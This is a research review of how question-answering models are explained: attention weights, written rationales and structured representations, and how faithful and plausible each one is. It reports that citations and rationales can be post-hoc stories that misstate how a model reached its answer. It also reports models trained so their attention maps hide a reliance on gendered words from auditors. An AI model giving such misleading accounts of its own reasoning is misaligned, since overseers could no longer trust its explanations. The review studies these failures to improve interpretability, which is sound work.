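# Faithfulness and plausibility of explanations for question-answering models: attention weights, written rationales and structured representations

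## Question-answering models, three forms of explanation, and what faithful and plausible mean

A question-answering model takes a question, often with a passage of text, and returns an answer. Some models select a span (a run of consecutive words) from the passage. Others choose from a list of options or generate new text. A model that generates text can draw on information stored in its parameters during training (its parametric memory) or on passages that a search component fetches. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the second approach, retrieval-augmented generation, as a retriever coupled to a generator, which often adds citations so that users can check the answer. Some questions are multi-hop, meaning that answering them requires combining two or more facts, which may be in different sentences or documents.

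Most current models of all these kinds are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use the context to compute a probability distribution, for instance over the next token. A transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens. An attention weight is the number that scales each token's contribution to this mix.

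Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. An explanation is an attempt to put the reason in a form a person can follow, and researchers have tried several.

### One question, explained three ways

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, a framework for explaining answers drawn from a text, use the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" The accompanying three-sentence Wikipedia passage is about a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki", adapted from a novel of the same name by Diana Wynne Jones and produced by Toshio Suzuki. The correct answer is Hayao Miyazaki, but the passage also names Jones as the writer of a work with the same title. Lamm and colleagues point out that without the words "the film", the question would have two possible answers.

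Suppose that a model answers "Hayao Miyazaki" and that someone extracts its attention weights over the passage. An invented result might look like this:

| Word in the passage | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| Miyazaki | 0.31 |
| written (opening sentence) | 0.22 |
| film (opening sentence) | 0.14 |
| Jones | 0.09 |
| novel | 0.05 |
| all other words together | 0.19 |

Displays usually show these weights as shading, with darker shading for larger weights. A display that keeps only the top few words shows a highlight, which is a part of the input marked as important for the answer, whatever method chose it. The map shows how much weight each word received but doesn't show any relations. For example, Jones received 0.09, but a reader cannot tell whether that weight counted for her, against her, or not at all.

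A rationale is a free-text explanation that a model generates. Here is another invented example, for the same answer: "The question is about the film. Miyazaki wrote and directed the film, while Jones wrote the novel behind it, so the answer is Hayao Miyazaki." This rationale explains why the answer is not Jones, which shading cannot do. When a model writes its reasons step by step before the answer and conditions the answer on them, the rationale is called a chain of thought. An explanation that the model produces after the answer is called post hoc, and it cannot have caused the answer.

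The remaining form is a structured representation, a discrete object with defined parts that links question, text and answer. It may be a graph, a decomposition of the question into simpler ones, a proof tree or a program. The QED analysis of this example is real, and has three steps:

1. Sentence selection: the opening sentence of the passage contains the answer.
2. Referential equality: "the film howl's moving castle" in the question and "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence refer to the same thing.
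3. Entailment: "X is a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film written and directed by ANSWER" entails "ANSWER wrote X".

An error in such an analysis can be traced to a specific step. If a system had answered "Diana Wynne Jones", its analysis would probably go wrong at the referential equality, by matching the film in the question to the novel in the passage. But the three steps describe how the text supports the answer, and an annotator can write them down without using a model. They don't establish whether a given model went through anything like them.

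### Two ways of sorting the forms

Lamm and colleagues order explanations by how much structure they have. Attention distributions and generated text have the least, elaborate discrete representations of meaning have the most, and QED falls in between.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. These classes differ slightly from the three forms in this report. An attention map is one of several ways to obtain a highlight, and people can also mark highlights by hand. The structured class covers explanations that people write in natural language under constraints, including two-fact chains for science questions and QED. An executable program fits that class poorly, although it belongs at the discrete end of Lamm and colleagues' scale.

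The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts methods that score pairs of text spans as a kind of highlight explanation. On the Miyazaki question, such a method could return the same two phrases that QED equates, but it would give the pair an importance score, whereas QED marks both phrases as referring to the same film.

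Papers differ in how they use the word "rationale". Some call highlights "extractive rationales", but Wiegreffe and Marasović report an argument for using "highlight" instead, because "rationale" implies human-like intent. Lamm and colleagues use "rationale" for any explanation, whatever its form, that appears to justify an output but has no guaranteed causal link to it.

### Faithful, plausible, or both

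Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, as later work often does. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people; Sun's definition adds that they should find it understandable. An explanation can have either property without the other.

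A model that always returns the first personal name in the passage would correctly answer "Hayao Miyazaki". The rationale above would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be unfaithful, because the model did not use the contrast between film and novel. "Miyazaki is the first person named" would be faithful, but most readers would not consider it a reason. If the sentence about the novel came first, the model would answer "Jones", and only someone who had seen the faithful explanation would expect this. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's answers.

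Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and runs after the model has decided. Its training favours text that resembles what people write, which makes the explanations plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached its decision. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

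One response is to build a system that is faithful by construction, meaning that it computes its answer only from the explanation it shows. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing any such claim. *On Explanations of Question Answering Models* (Villarreal and Ye, 2020) describes an example from Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues, in which a system turns the question "Are all dogs black?", asked about an image, into a program that finds the dogs, filters the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The program can return the right answer, "false", even when its modules don't do what their names describe. A flexible counting module, for example, may do work meant for the finding and filtering modules. The program still produces the answer, but the module names give a misleading explanation of how it does so.

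### Useful, or supported by the text

Utility is how much an explanation helps a person do a task, such as spotting a wrong answer. Good results on such a task don't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a fictional system. The system marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong, so the marked words have nothing to do with how the model decided. Users still make better decisions, because they soon learn to accept the displays that look sensible and reject the odd ones.

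Lamm and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a system's answers were correct. Raters who saw QED explanations judged 70.2% of the answers accurately, compared with 67.5% for raters who saw none, and the explanations helped most when the answers were wrong. The experimenters had entered the explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model, so the gain is evidence only that the explanations were useful.

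An explanation is grounded if the source text supports it. *GRACE* (2026) applies a similar standard to questions, counting a question as grounded if the passage alone is enough to derive and verify the correct answer. The Miyazaki question meets this standard, but a question about which new fact would weaken an argument does not, because its answer requires information that isn't in the passage.

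Citations show most clearly that a grounded explanation can still be unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that states as much. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then looked for a document that supported it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is the same either way, so checking the document against the answer cannot show whether the answer came from the document.

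Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, typically two to four tokens long, appended them to other documents without any supporting context, and ran the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but never cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. These rates suggest that the model often cites a document because it contains matching words. They do not show directly that the answer came from memory, and the researchers concede that the test assumes the insertion leaves the model's internal processing unchanged. *Attributable Post-Rationalization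 in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with an added control.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly where an answer comes from. In the running example, its method would replace "Hayao Miyazaki" with a false name throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and ask the question again. The model used the passage if it returns the false name, and relied on memory if it still returns Miyazaki. If it returns both names or neither, the case is undecided.

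Conversely, a model may misread a document and cite it for a statement that the document does not contain. Wallat and colleagues do not call such a citation faithful, because their definition requires the document to support the statement as well as causally influence it. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, the citation is faithful because it identifies what the model used, even though it is ungrounded. Readers may need to check which definition a paper uses, because *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on text generation has traditionally used "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the input, or groundedness.

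### Why faithfulness comes in degrees, and only through proxies

No one can directly observe a model's reasoning to check whether an explanation matches it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment cannot replace this check, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that human ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing explanations with correct answers does not work either, because it brings in what the model should have done, and an explanation also has to work when the model's answer is wrong.

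Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. An erasure test deletes or isolates the highlighted words and measures how the prediction changes. A hint test adds a cue to the question and, if the cue changes the answer, checks whether the rationale mentions it. Other tests use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal states, or ablation, which removes or disables part of the input or the model to see what depended on it.

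Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that the tests of their day relied on, none of which can be taken for granted. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. However, the crude first-name model and a careful one would agree on every passage in a test set where the right name happens to come first. The prediction assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar. This is easier to refute with one counterexample than to confirm for all inputs. The linearity assumption, which many tests of highlights rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. Independence seems doubtful in the Miyazaki question, where the word "film" matters because the passage also mentions a novel.

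*RFEval* (2026) treats generated text as an external artefact that need not correspond to the model's computation, so it judges faithfulness from the model's textual behaviour. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts two definitions of faithfulness. The first requires only that the steps and the answer be consistent. The second is interventional and requires that the answer change accordingly when a step is changed. The second is stricter, because a consistent chain may still have been constructed post hoc.

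The proxies also give inconsistent results. Sun trained models to improve on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. It is therefore best to report a score as the result of a particular test rather than as a measure of faithfulness in general.

Even a perfect test would rarely find an explanation completely faithful. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model did for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and criticize researchers for repeatedly refuting methods by counterexample, because they think a counterexample is almost guaranteed to exist. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, a method might work well for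 questions that one sentence can answer but badly for multi-hop questions. They left how to measure the degree of faithfulness as an open challenge.

### The order of work

The first step is to decide what the explanation is for, because its purpose determines which property matters most. A developer looking for something like the first-name rule needs faithfulness, whereas a user deciding whether to accept "Hayao Miyazaki" may need only utility and a grounded quotation. The next step is to produce the explanation in a form that can express the relevant reason. A highlight, for example, cannot show why Jones is the wrong writer.

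Researchers should test an explanation on the model before testing it on people, so that they don't mistake persuasive writing for faithfulness. Tests on people then need a task, such as catching errors, in addition to ratings of how good the explanation seems. Finally, researchers should consider the annotation and computation the explanation requires, and any loss of accuracy. In the work that Villarreal and Ye present, the more expressive modules answered more questions correctly but were less faithful.

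## Using attention weights to explain an answer

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it answers a question, so an attention map requires no extra training or generated text. It requires several choices about which weights to show, and these choices can change which words rank highest.

### From the formula to a highlight

A head is the part of a transformer that computes one set of attention weights, and each layer contains several heads. To update the representation at one position in the text, a head computes a query vector q from that position. For every position i that it can draw on, it also computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It combines them in three steps:

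1. Score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector.
2. Weight: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. Output: Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ.

Suppose a head can attend to only three names in the Miyazaki passage, and it scores "Miyazaki" 2, "Jones" 1 and "Suzuki" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head distributes the same total even when nothing in the passage is relevant to the question.

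To turn these numbers into a map, researchers first choose which position's weights to read. For a model that generates text, this is the position from which it predicts a token of the answer. Researchers usually average the weights over the answer's tokens if there are several, and add up the weights on a passage word that is split into several tokens.

The harder choice is which layer and head to read. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for every token of the answer. An explanation can show a single head, the average of the heads in one layer (often the last), or the average of all heads across all layers. Averaging avoids picking a head, but it gives equal weight to a head that locates the answer and one that always attends to the first token of the prompt.

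### Why a weight on a position is not a weight on a word

The vector at each position initially represents only the token there and its place in the text, but every layer mixes in information from other positions. A weight on the position of "novel" in layer 20 therefore applies to whatever the previous 19 layers have gathered there, which may include much of what the passage says about Miyazaki. An attention map shows this weight only as shading on the word "novel".

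*How Do LLMs Cite?* provides direct evidence of such mixing. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice with the same wording, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Copying only the internal vector at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run into the other could restore or break the model's tendency to add a citation, which shows that the vector carried information about the document.

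Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace the mixing back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with an identity matrix because each position also keeps its own earlier content. Multiplying these matrices through the layers gives a score for every input word. In a two-layer model, for example, the answer position might give the position of "novel" a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, while the position of "novel" splits its attention equally between itself and "film" in the first. After averaging with the identity matrix, the second-layer weight becomes 0.4, and the first-layer weights become 0.75 for "novel" and 0.25 for "film". Along this route, rollout gives "novel" a score of 0.30 and "film" a score of 0.10, whereas the raw map would show 0.8 for "novel" and nothing for "film".

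In the same year, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues scored each position by the length of its value vector after scaling by the attention weight. A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little. In BERT, an early transformer, they found that many large weights on separator tokens multiplied short vectors and contributed little.

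Both methods bring the map closer to the model's computation, but they leave out the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the feed-forward blocks that a transformer applies to each position between attention steps. These blocks can change the content at a position considerably. Rollout also ignores the value vectors.

### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in a simpler kind of model, which has no heads to choose between. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produces a vector for each word. A single attention step weights those vectors by their match to the question, and an output layer predicts the answer from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace trained such models on eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets. One of the question-answering datasets, bAbI,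 contains artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts. The other contains CNN news articles with fill-in-the-blank questions, each answered by one of the article's anonymised names.

They reasoned that attention weights that explain predictions faithfully should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, with the attention held fixed, and leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. For each example they ranked the words by attention and by each measure, then compared the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words alike and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The table gives the average τ for question answering. Its last column is for an "averaging" model, which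 replaces the BiLSTM and processes each word without its neighbours.

| Task | BiLSTM accuracy | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

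A τ of 0.20 means that, ties aside, attention and gradients put about 60% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations with gradients were lower here than on most of the classification tasks, where they were usually between 0.35 and 0.47. The last column supports Jain and Wallace's explanation that each BiLSTM vector is influenced by the whole text, while the map displays its weight as if it belonged to a single word. The averaging model does not mix words in this way, and its weights agree much better with the gradients, but it was also considerably worse at answering questions.

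The BiLSTM got many of the two- and three-fact questions wrong, so those results are weaker evidence about multi-hop questions than they look. Kendall's τ also counts the order of all the unimportant words, which may be mostly noise. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

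A more basic objection to comparing measures is that a low correlation with another measure counts against attention only if the other measure is close to right. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a review of disputes over explanation methods, cites later work by Michael Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Jain and Wallace claimed only that poor agreement with several such measures should make practitioners cautious, not that gradients were the truth.

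Their other experiments changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each example and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost the same. On the question-answering tasks, they allowed at most 0.05 of the total probability to move between answers. They measured how much two sets of weights differed by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69.

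In every dataset, Jain and Wallace found many cases where a word received a high weight but a very different set of weights gave effectively the same output. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The model attended to "garden" in Sandra's sentence. A search for alternative weights moved the attention to "garden" in John's sentence, and the output changed by only 0.003. A reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of weights, since the second suggests that the model confused the two people. Jain and Wallace concluded that one cannot explain a prediction by saying that the model attended to particular words if attending elsewhere would have led to the same prediction.

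### The reply, and why it stops short of question answering

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed what the altered weights showed. A trained model computes its attention weights from parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights for each example separately, independently of those parameters, so they had not shown that any model would compute such weights.

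Wiegreffe and Pinter's other argument is that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". The model may have relied on the weights it computed even if other weights would have produced the same output. Alternative weights are also easy to find when a classifier reads a 179-word film review and outputs a single number to label it positive or negative.

They proposed four tests, each of which compares the learned weights with some baseline:

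1. **Is attention needed?** They retrained each model with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, because a model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. **How much do the weights vary anyway?** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For short film-review sentences the weights stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, so finding different weights for those patients is less impressive.
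3. **Do the weights help another model?** They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On long film reviews it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
4. **Can a whole model learn different weights?** They trained an adversary to match the original model's predictions on every example while moving its attention as far away as possible.

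The adversary's training minimised the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention, so a larger λ favoured attention weights further from the ordinary model's. On long film reviews, one adversary reached an average attention divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. But when the researchers gave this adversary's weights to the simple network, the network scored only 0.700, well below its score with equal weights.

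Wiegreffe and Pinter read this as evidence that ordinary training teaches attention something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but it concerns the task more than the model. The adversary predicted as well as the ordinary model while its attention map highlighted unhelpful words, so good accuracy does not guarantee an informative map. They acknowledge that the adversaries should concern anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation", but argue that attention can still legitimately provide plausible explanations.

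They ran all four tests on binary classification and left question answering to future work. Their reply on question answering is therefore limited to the two arguments and some remarks on the original results. They point out that random shuffling preserved predictions much less well on the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the tasks. They also note that in the published question-answering examples, the search had only moved attention to another occurrence of the correct word. In the story about Sandra, both positions hold the word "garden", and the output layer needs only that word. Attention would probably pass the first test on a 761-word news article, because equal weights would blur dozens of names together, but someone who relies on attention maps for such a model should run the tests on it.

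Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith (2019) zeroed out attention weights and checked whether the model's decision changed. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) summarise the result as a partial success, since attention weights predicted the effect of removing them, though less well than gradients did. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues objected in 2019 that earlier work had examined only one type of task. According to Chaszczewicz, they claimed that attention explains more in other types.

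Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed a practical way to train models whose attention weights are misleading. They penalised models during training for attending to chosen words, such as gendered words in biographies from which a model predicts a person's occupation. The models learned to give these words very little weight but continued to use them. An attention map from such a model could wrongly reassure an auditor looking for bias, so a map from a developer who has a reason to mislead is not trustworthy without an independent test.

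### One head that points to the answer

Researchers studying large language models have moved from asking whether attention explains predictions to asking which attention heads do. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) searched for the heads and MLPs that cause a model to copy its answer from a passage. They call these components and the connections between them a circuit.

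To know whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's parametric memory, they took 1,000 factual questions, had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each, and altered the answer in the passage. For instance, Vinson Massif is in Antarctica, but one version of its passage places it in Africa, so a model that answers "Africa" must have taken the answer from the passage. Another version replaces the place name with a dash, so a model that answers "Antarctica" must have used its parametric memory.

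To measure a component's effect, they ran the model once on the altered passage and once on a corrupted input about an unrelated subject. They copied the component's output from the corrupted run into the altered-passage run and restored all other components to their original values. If the probability of the model's answer then fell sharply, the component contributed directly to that answer. They ranked the components by this effect and added them to a group one at a time until replacing the group's outputs nearly eliminated the answer.

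About ten attention heads were enough for answers from the passage in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. Answers from memory involved more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered more. The two sets of heads overlapped little. Disabling the passage circuit also reduced accuracy on three established question-answering datasets by more than disabling a random circuit did, which suggests the circuit is not specific to the artificial passages.

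A few heads in the passage circuit concentrated their attention on the answer, most clearly head 24 of layer 17 in Llama-3-8B. Others spread their attention more widely or attended to the last token of the prompt. Basu and colleagues built a method called AttnAttrib on a single head that concentrates on the answer. As the model generates each token of its answer, the method records the passage sentence to which that head gives the highest weight. It then ranks the recorded sentences and returns the top few as the source of the answer. The method runs in the same pass that produces the answer.

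AttnAttrib identified the annotated source more accurately than asking the model for its source, searching for the most similar sentence, or using gradients. It was less accurate when the answer drew on several sentences. On HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions, the F1 score for Llama-3-8B fell from 0.59 on the simplest questions to 0.51 with one more step and 0.43 on the few questions with the longest chains. Basu and colleagues suggest using multi-hop questions to select the head for answers that draw on several sentences. For Llama-3-8B, selecting with 200 questions yielded the same heads as selecting with 1,000.

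This is much better evidence for using attention to explain an answer than the early attention maps provided. The researchers chose the head because intervening on it changed the answer. They also multiplied the attention scores on the answer's position in the passage by ten in the top three layers of the circuit, and the model switched to answering from the passage for 92% of the questions it had been answering from memory.

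The accuracy scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because annotators marked the sentences that contain the correct answer, and a method can find those sentences whether or not the model used them. The datasets with altered answers provide better evidence, since a model that repeats a false answer must have found it in the passage. For long answers, Basu and colleagues also deleted the sentences that the head selected and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Deleting AttnAttrib's sentences consistently changed the probability more than deleting those selected by the rival methods.

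### When the answer came from memory

The right head does not always show where an answer came from. Basu and colleagues examined the same head on the passages with the dash, when the model answered from memory, and found that it still attended strongly to the place where the answer should have been. If the passage said "Located in —" and the model answered "Antarctica" from memory, AttnAttrib would return the sentence with the dash as the source.

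A reader would notice that mistake because the sentence doesn't contain the answer. The mistake would be harder to notice in the ordinary case, where the passage does contain the answer. If the passage correctly places Vinson Massif in Antarctica and the model also remembers this, the head would probably highlight "Antarctica" whichever source the model used. The experiment did not test that case, and the head may behave somewhat differently there because a dash is unusual in a passage. But nothing in the results suggests that a reader could use the head's weights to tell whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

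The head therefore seems to locate the part of the passage relevant to the question, while other components determine whether the model uses it. The highlight can be grounded and still unfaithful, as Wallat and colleagues describe for citations. Basu and colleagues added the highlighted text to the prompt and asked the question again, which improved accuracy by up to 9% on the established datasets. The second prompt can correct an answer from memory because the head finds the relevant text even when the model has not used it.

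Such a head may be enough to show a user where to look in a long document. But a claim that the model took its answer from that passage also needs a test like the one in *Cited but Unused*, which puts a false answer in the passage.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not look for one head. Their method, AT2, uses all of them and learns how far to rely on each. It first splits the context into sources, which may be tokens, sentences or whole passages. For each head, it adds up the attention on the tokens of a source and averages this over the tokens of the generated text. The score of source i is then

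score(i) = Σₕ θₕ · attentionₕ(i),

where h runs over every head in every layer and θₕ is a learned coefficient. Averaging all the heads amounts to making every θₕ equal.

The researchers learned the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and measured how probable the original response remained. They did this 32 times per example, then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the measured probabilities. Explaining a new answer then requires no more ablations.

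In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. It added that he made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to those three distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a token with no apparent connection to the added statement, whereas AT2 identified tokens related to the field goals.

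The researchers tested AT2 on summaries and several kinds of questions, including multi-hop ones. They measured how much the response's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. AT2 did about as well as fitting a new model to many ablations for each answer, and consistently better than gradients or averaged attention. It also worked for tracing the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B back to sentences in its chain of thought.

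The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread across the network in the other two models. They therefore give no simple rule for choosing a layer, and they do not support common shortcuts such as showing the last layer. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task in question, so one round of training per model may be enough.

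Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim faithfulness only in the sense that the scores represent the effects of removing sources, a definition they use in both training and evaluation. This definition also assumes that the effect of removing several sources is the sum of their separate effects, which is doubtful when two facts are useful only together, as in a multi-hop question.

AT2 may have the same problem when a model answers from memory. Its training rewards correlation within each example, which stays the same if all the effects of removing sources are a hundred times smaller. AT2 therefore learns to rank sources against each other, but its training does little to teach it whether the context as a whole mattered. If the model can answer without the context, a sentence can rank first even though removing it may hardly change the response. A user can check by removing the top sources once and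 measuring how much the probability of the response drops.

### How a model decides to cite

Many systems have the model cite its sources in the text instead of using attention maps. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined whether a model's decision to cite a document depends on whether it uses that document. The researchers copied internal vectors between paired runs, like those on the Uganda question, and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop.

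No single head appeared to control citation. The process seems to begin when an early MLP enriches the representation of the entity in the document, for example "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The model then matches it to "Uganda" in the question, and many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 carry the signal forward. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%, which suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

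The study found that the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on the citation. It should have been among the main ones if the citation recorded where the answer came from. The citation seems to depend heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same entity, and a document can mention Uganda without supplying the answer. This would also help explain why the model that Wallat and colleagues tested so often cited documents into which they had merely inserted a matching phrase, although that model was different and much larger.

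The researchers could also adjust citation directly. Amplifying the components that promote citation by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Weakening the components that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, where a correct citation had to name all the required documents and no others, the same amplification raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. Because a modest adjustment can add citations while barely changing the answers, the number of citations in a response is poor evidence of how much the model relied on its documents.

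The study covers one model, mostly with one document at a time. The researchers did not map the circuit that produces the answer, so they can't say how far it overlaps with the components that produce the citation. Basu and colleagues mapped such an answer circuit in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, but comparing the two lists of components would not settle the question because the models, prompts and measurements differ. Settling it would require both analyses on the same model and questions.

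## Having the model write a rationale

Unlike an attention map or a citation, a written rationale can state how the words of a question bear on its answer. But a model generates a rationale one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it describes how the model reached its answer. What a rationale can explain depends largely on whether the model writes it after the answer, before the answer, or learns to produce both together.

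### Three orders of generation

Let x be the question with any accompanying passage, y the answer and z the rationale. Sun gives a formula for each order, where "~" means the model draws a text from a probability distribution. The distributions p₁ and p₂ may belong to separate models.

In the answer-first order, the system answers and then explains:

y ~ p₁(y | x), then z ~ p₂(z | x, y)

The rationale does not appear in p₁, so it is post hoc and can at best accurately report a computation that has already finished. A model that explains its own answer might manage this, because it can still draw on the internal states that produced the answer. A separate explainer receives only the question and the answer, so it can at best guess why a model would choose that answer. When a rationale is unfaithful, it is usually an invented story. A separate explainer would write the same story whether "Miyazaki"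 came from the first-name rule or from a careful reading.

In the rationale-first order, the system explains and then answers:

z ~ p₁(z | x), then y ~ p₂(y | x, z)

When a system writes a rationale and then uses it to answer, the rationale can help cause the answer. At best, it explains the step from rationale to answer, but not why the system wrote that rationale. If the answering step also receives the question, it can ignore the rationale. Designers can prevent this by withholding the question, which makes the system faithful by construction. The rationale may still leak the answer without giving a reason for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, a method for scoring rationales, give the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the vacuous rationale "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The answering step only has to copy "refrigerator",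 so the system effectively chose the answer while writing the rationale.

In the joint order, one model learns to produce both:

(y, z) ~ p(y, z | x)

At best, the answer and the rationale come from the same reasoning, but the model may instead learn to answer and to explain as two separate skills. The joint probability p(y, z | x) can be factored as either p(y | x) · p(z | x, y) or p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), so it does not determine whether the answer y or the rationale z comes first. A model that writes from left to right must still generate one of them first. Many joint models write the answer first, so their rationales are post hoc even though the same parameters produce both.

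Chen and colleagues compared rationales from several of these arrangements. Their score is

REV = log g(y | z, b) − log g′(y | b),

where b is a vacuous sentence that merely combines the question with the answer, and g and g′ are models trained to predict the answer with and without the rationale. A rationale that only restates the answer scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

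On ECQA, a dataset of multiple-choice commonsense questions, human rationales averaged 0.79. A T5 model (a text-to-text transformer) scored 0.78 when it only had to explain the correct answer it was given, 0.58 when it wrote its own answer first, and 0.56 when it wrote the rationale first. The rationale-first order also scored lowest on the three other datasets. This may be partly because the researchers chose its answers by comparing how probable each option was after the rationale, a method they acknowledge can weaken the match between rationale and answer. The score also measures only how much new support a rationale gives its answer, so a rationale made up after the answer was chosen can still score high.

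### From CoS-E to reasoning models

In 2019, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues released CoS-E, which adds human-written rationales to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Highlighting words in the question couldn't express this, because the question doesn't contain the fact that connects it to the answer. Rajani and colleagues tried having the model write its rationale before choosing an answer and after choosing one.

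The dataset is small and uneven. Its first version has 7,610 training questions and its second has 9,741, with known noise in the rationales. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the human rationales in the second version scored 0.24, while those from a model that explained the correct answers scored 0.41. A model trained to imitate such human rationales also learns their faults. ECQA, released in 2021, has better rationales, which also explain why the other options are wrong.

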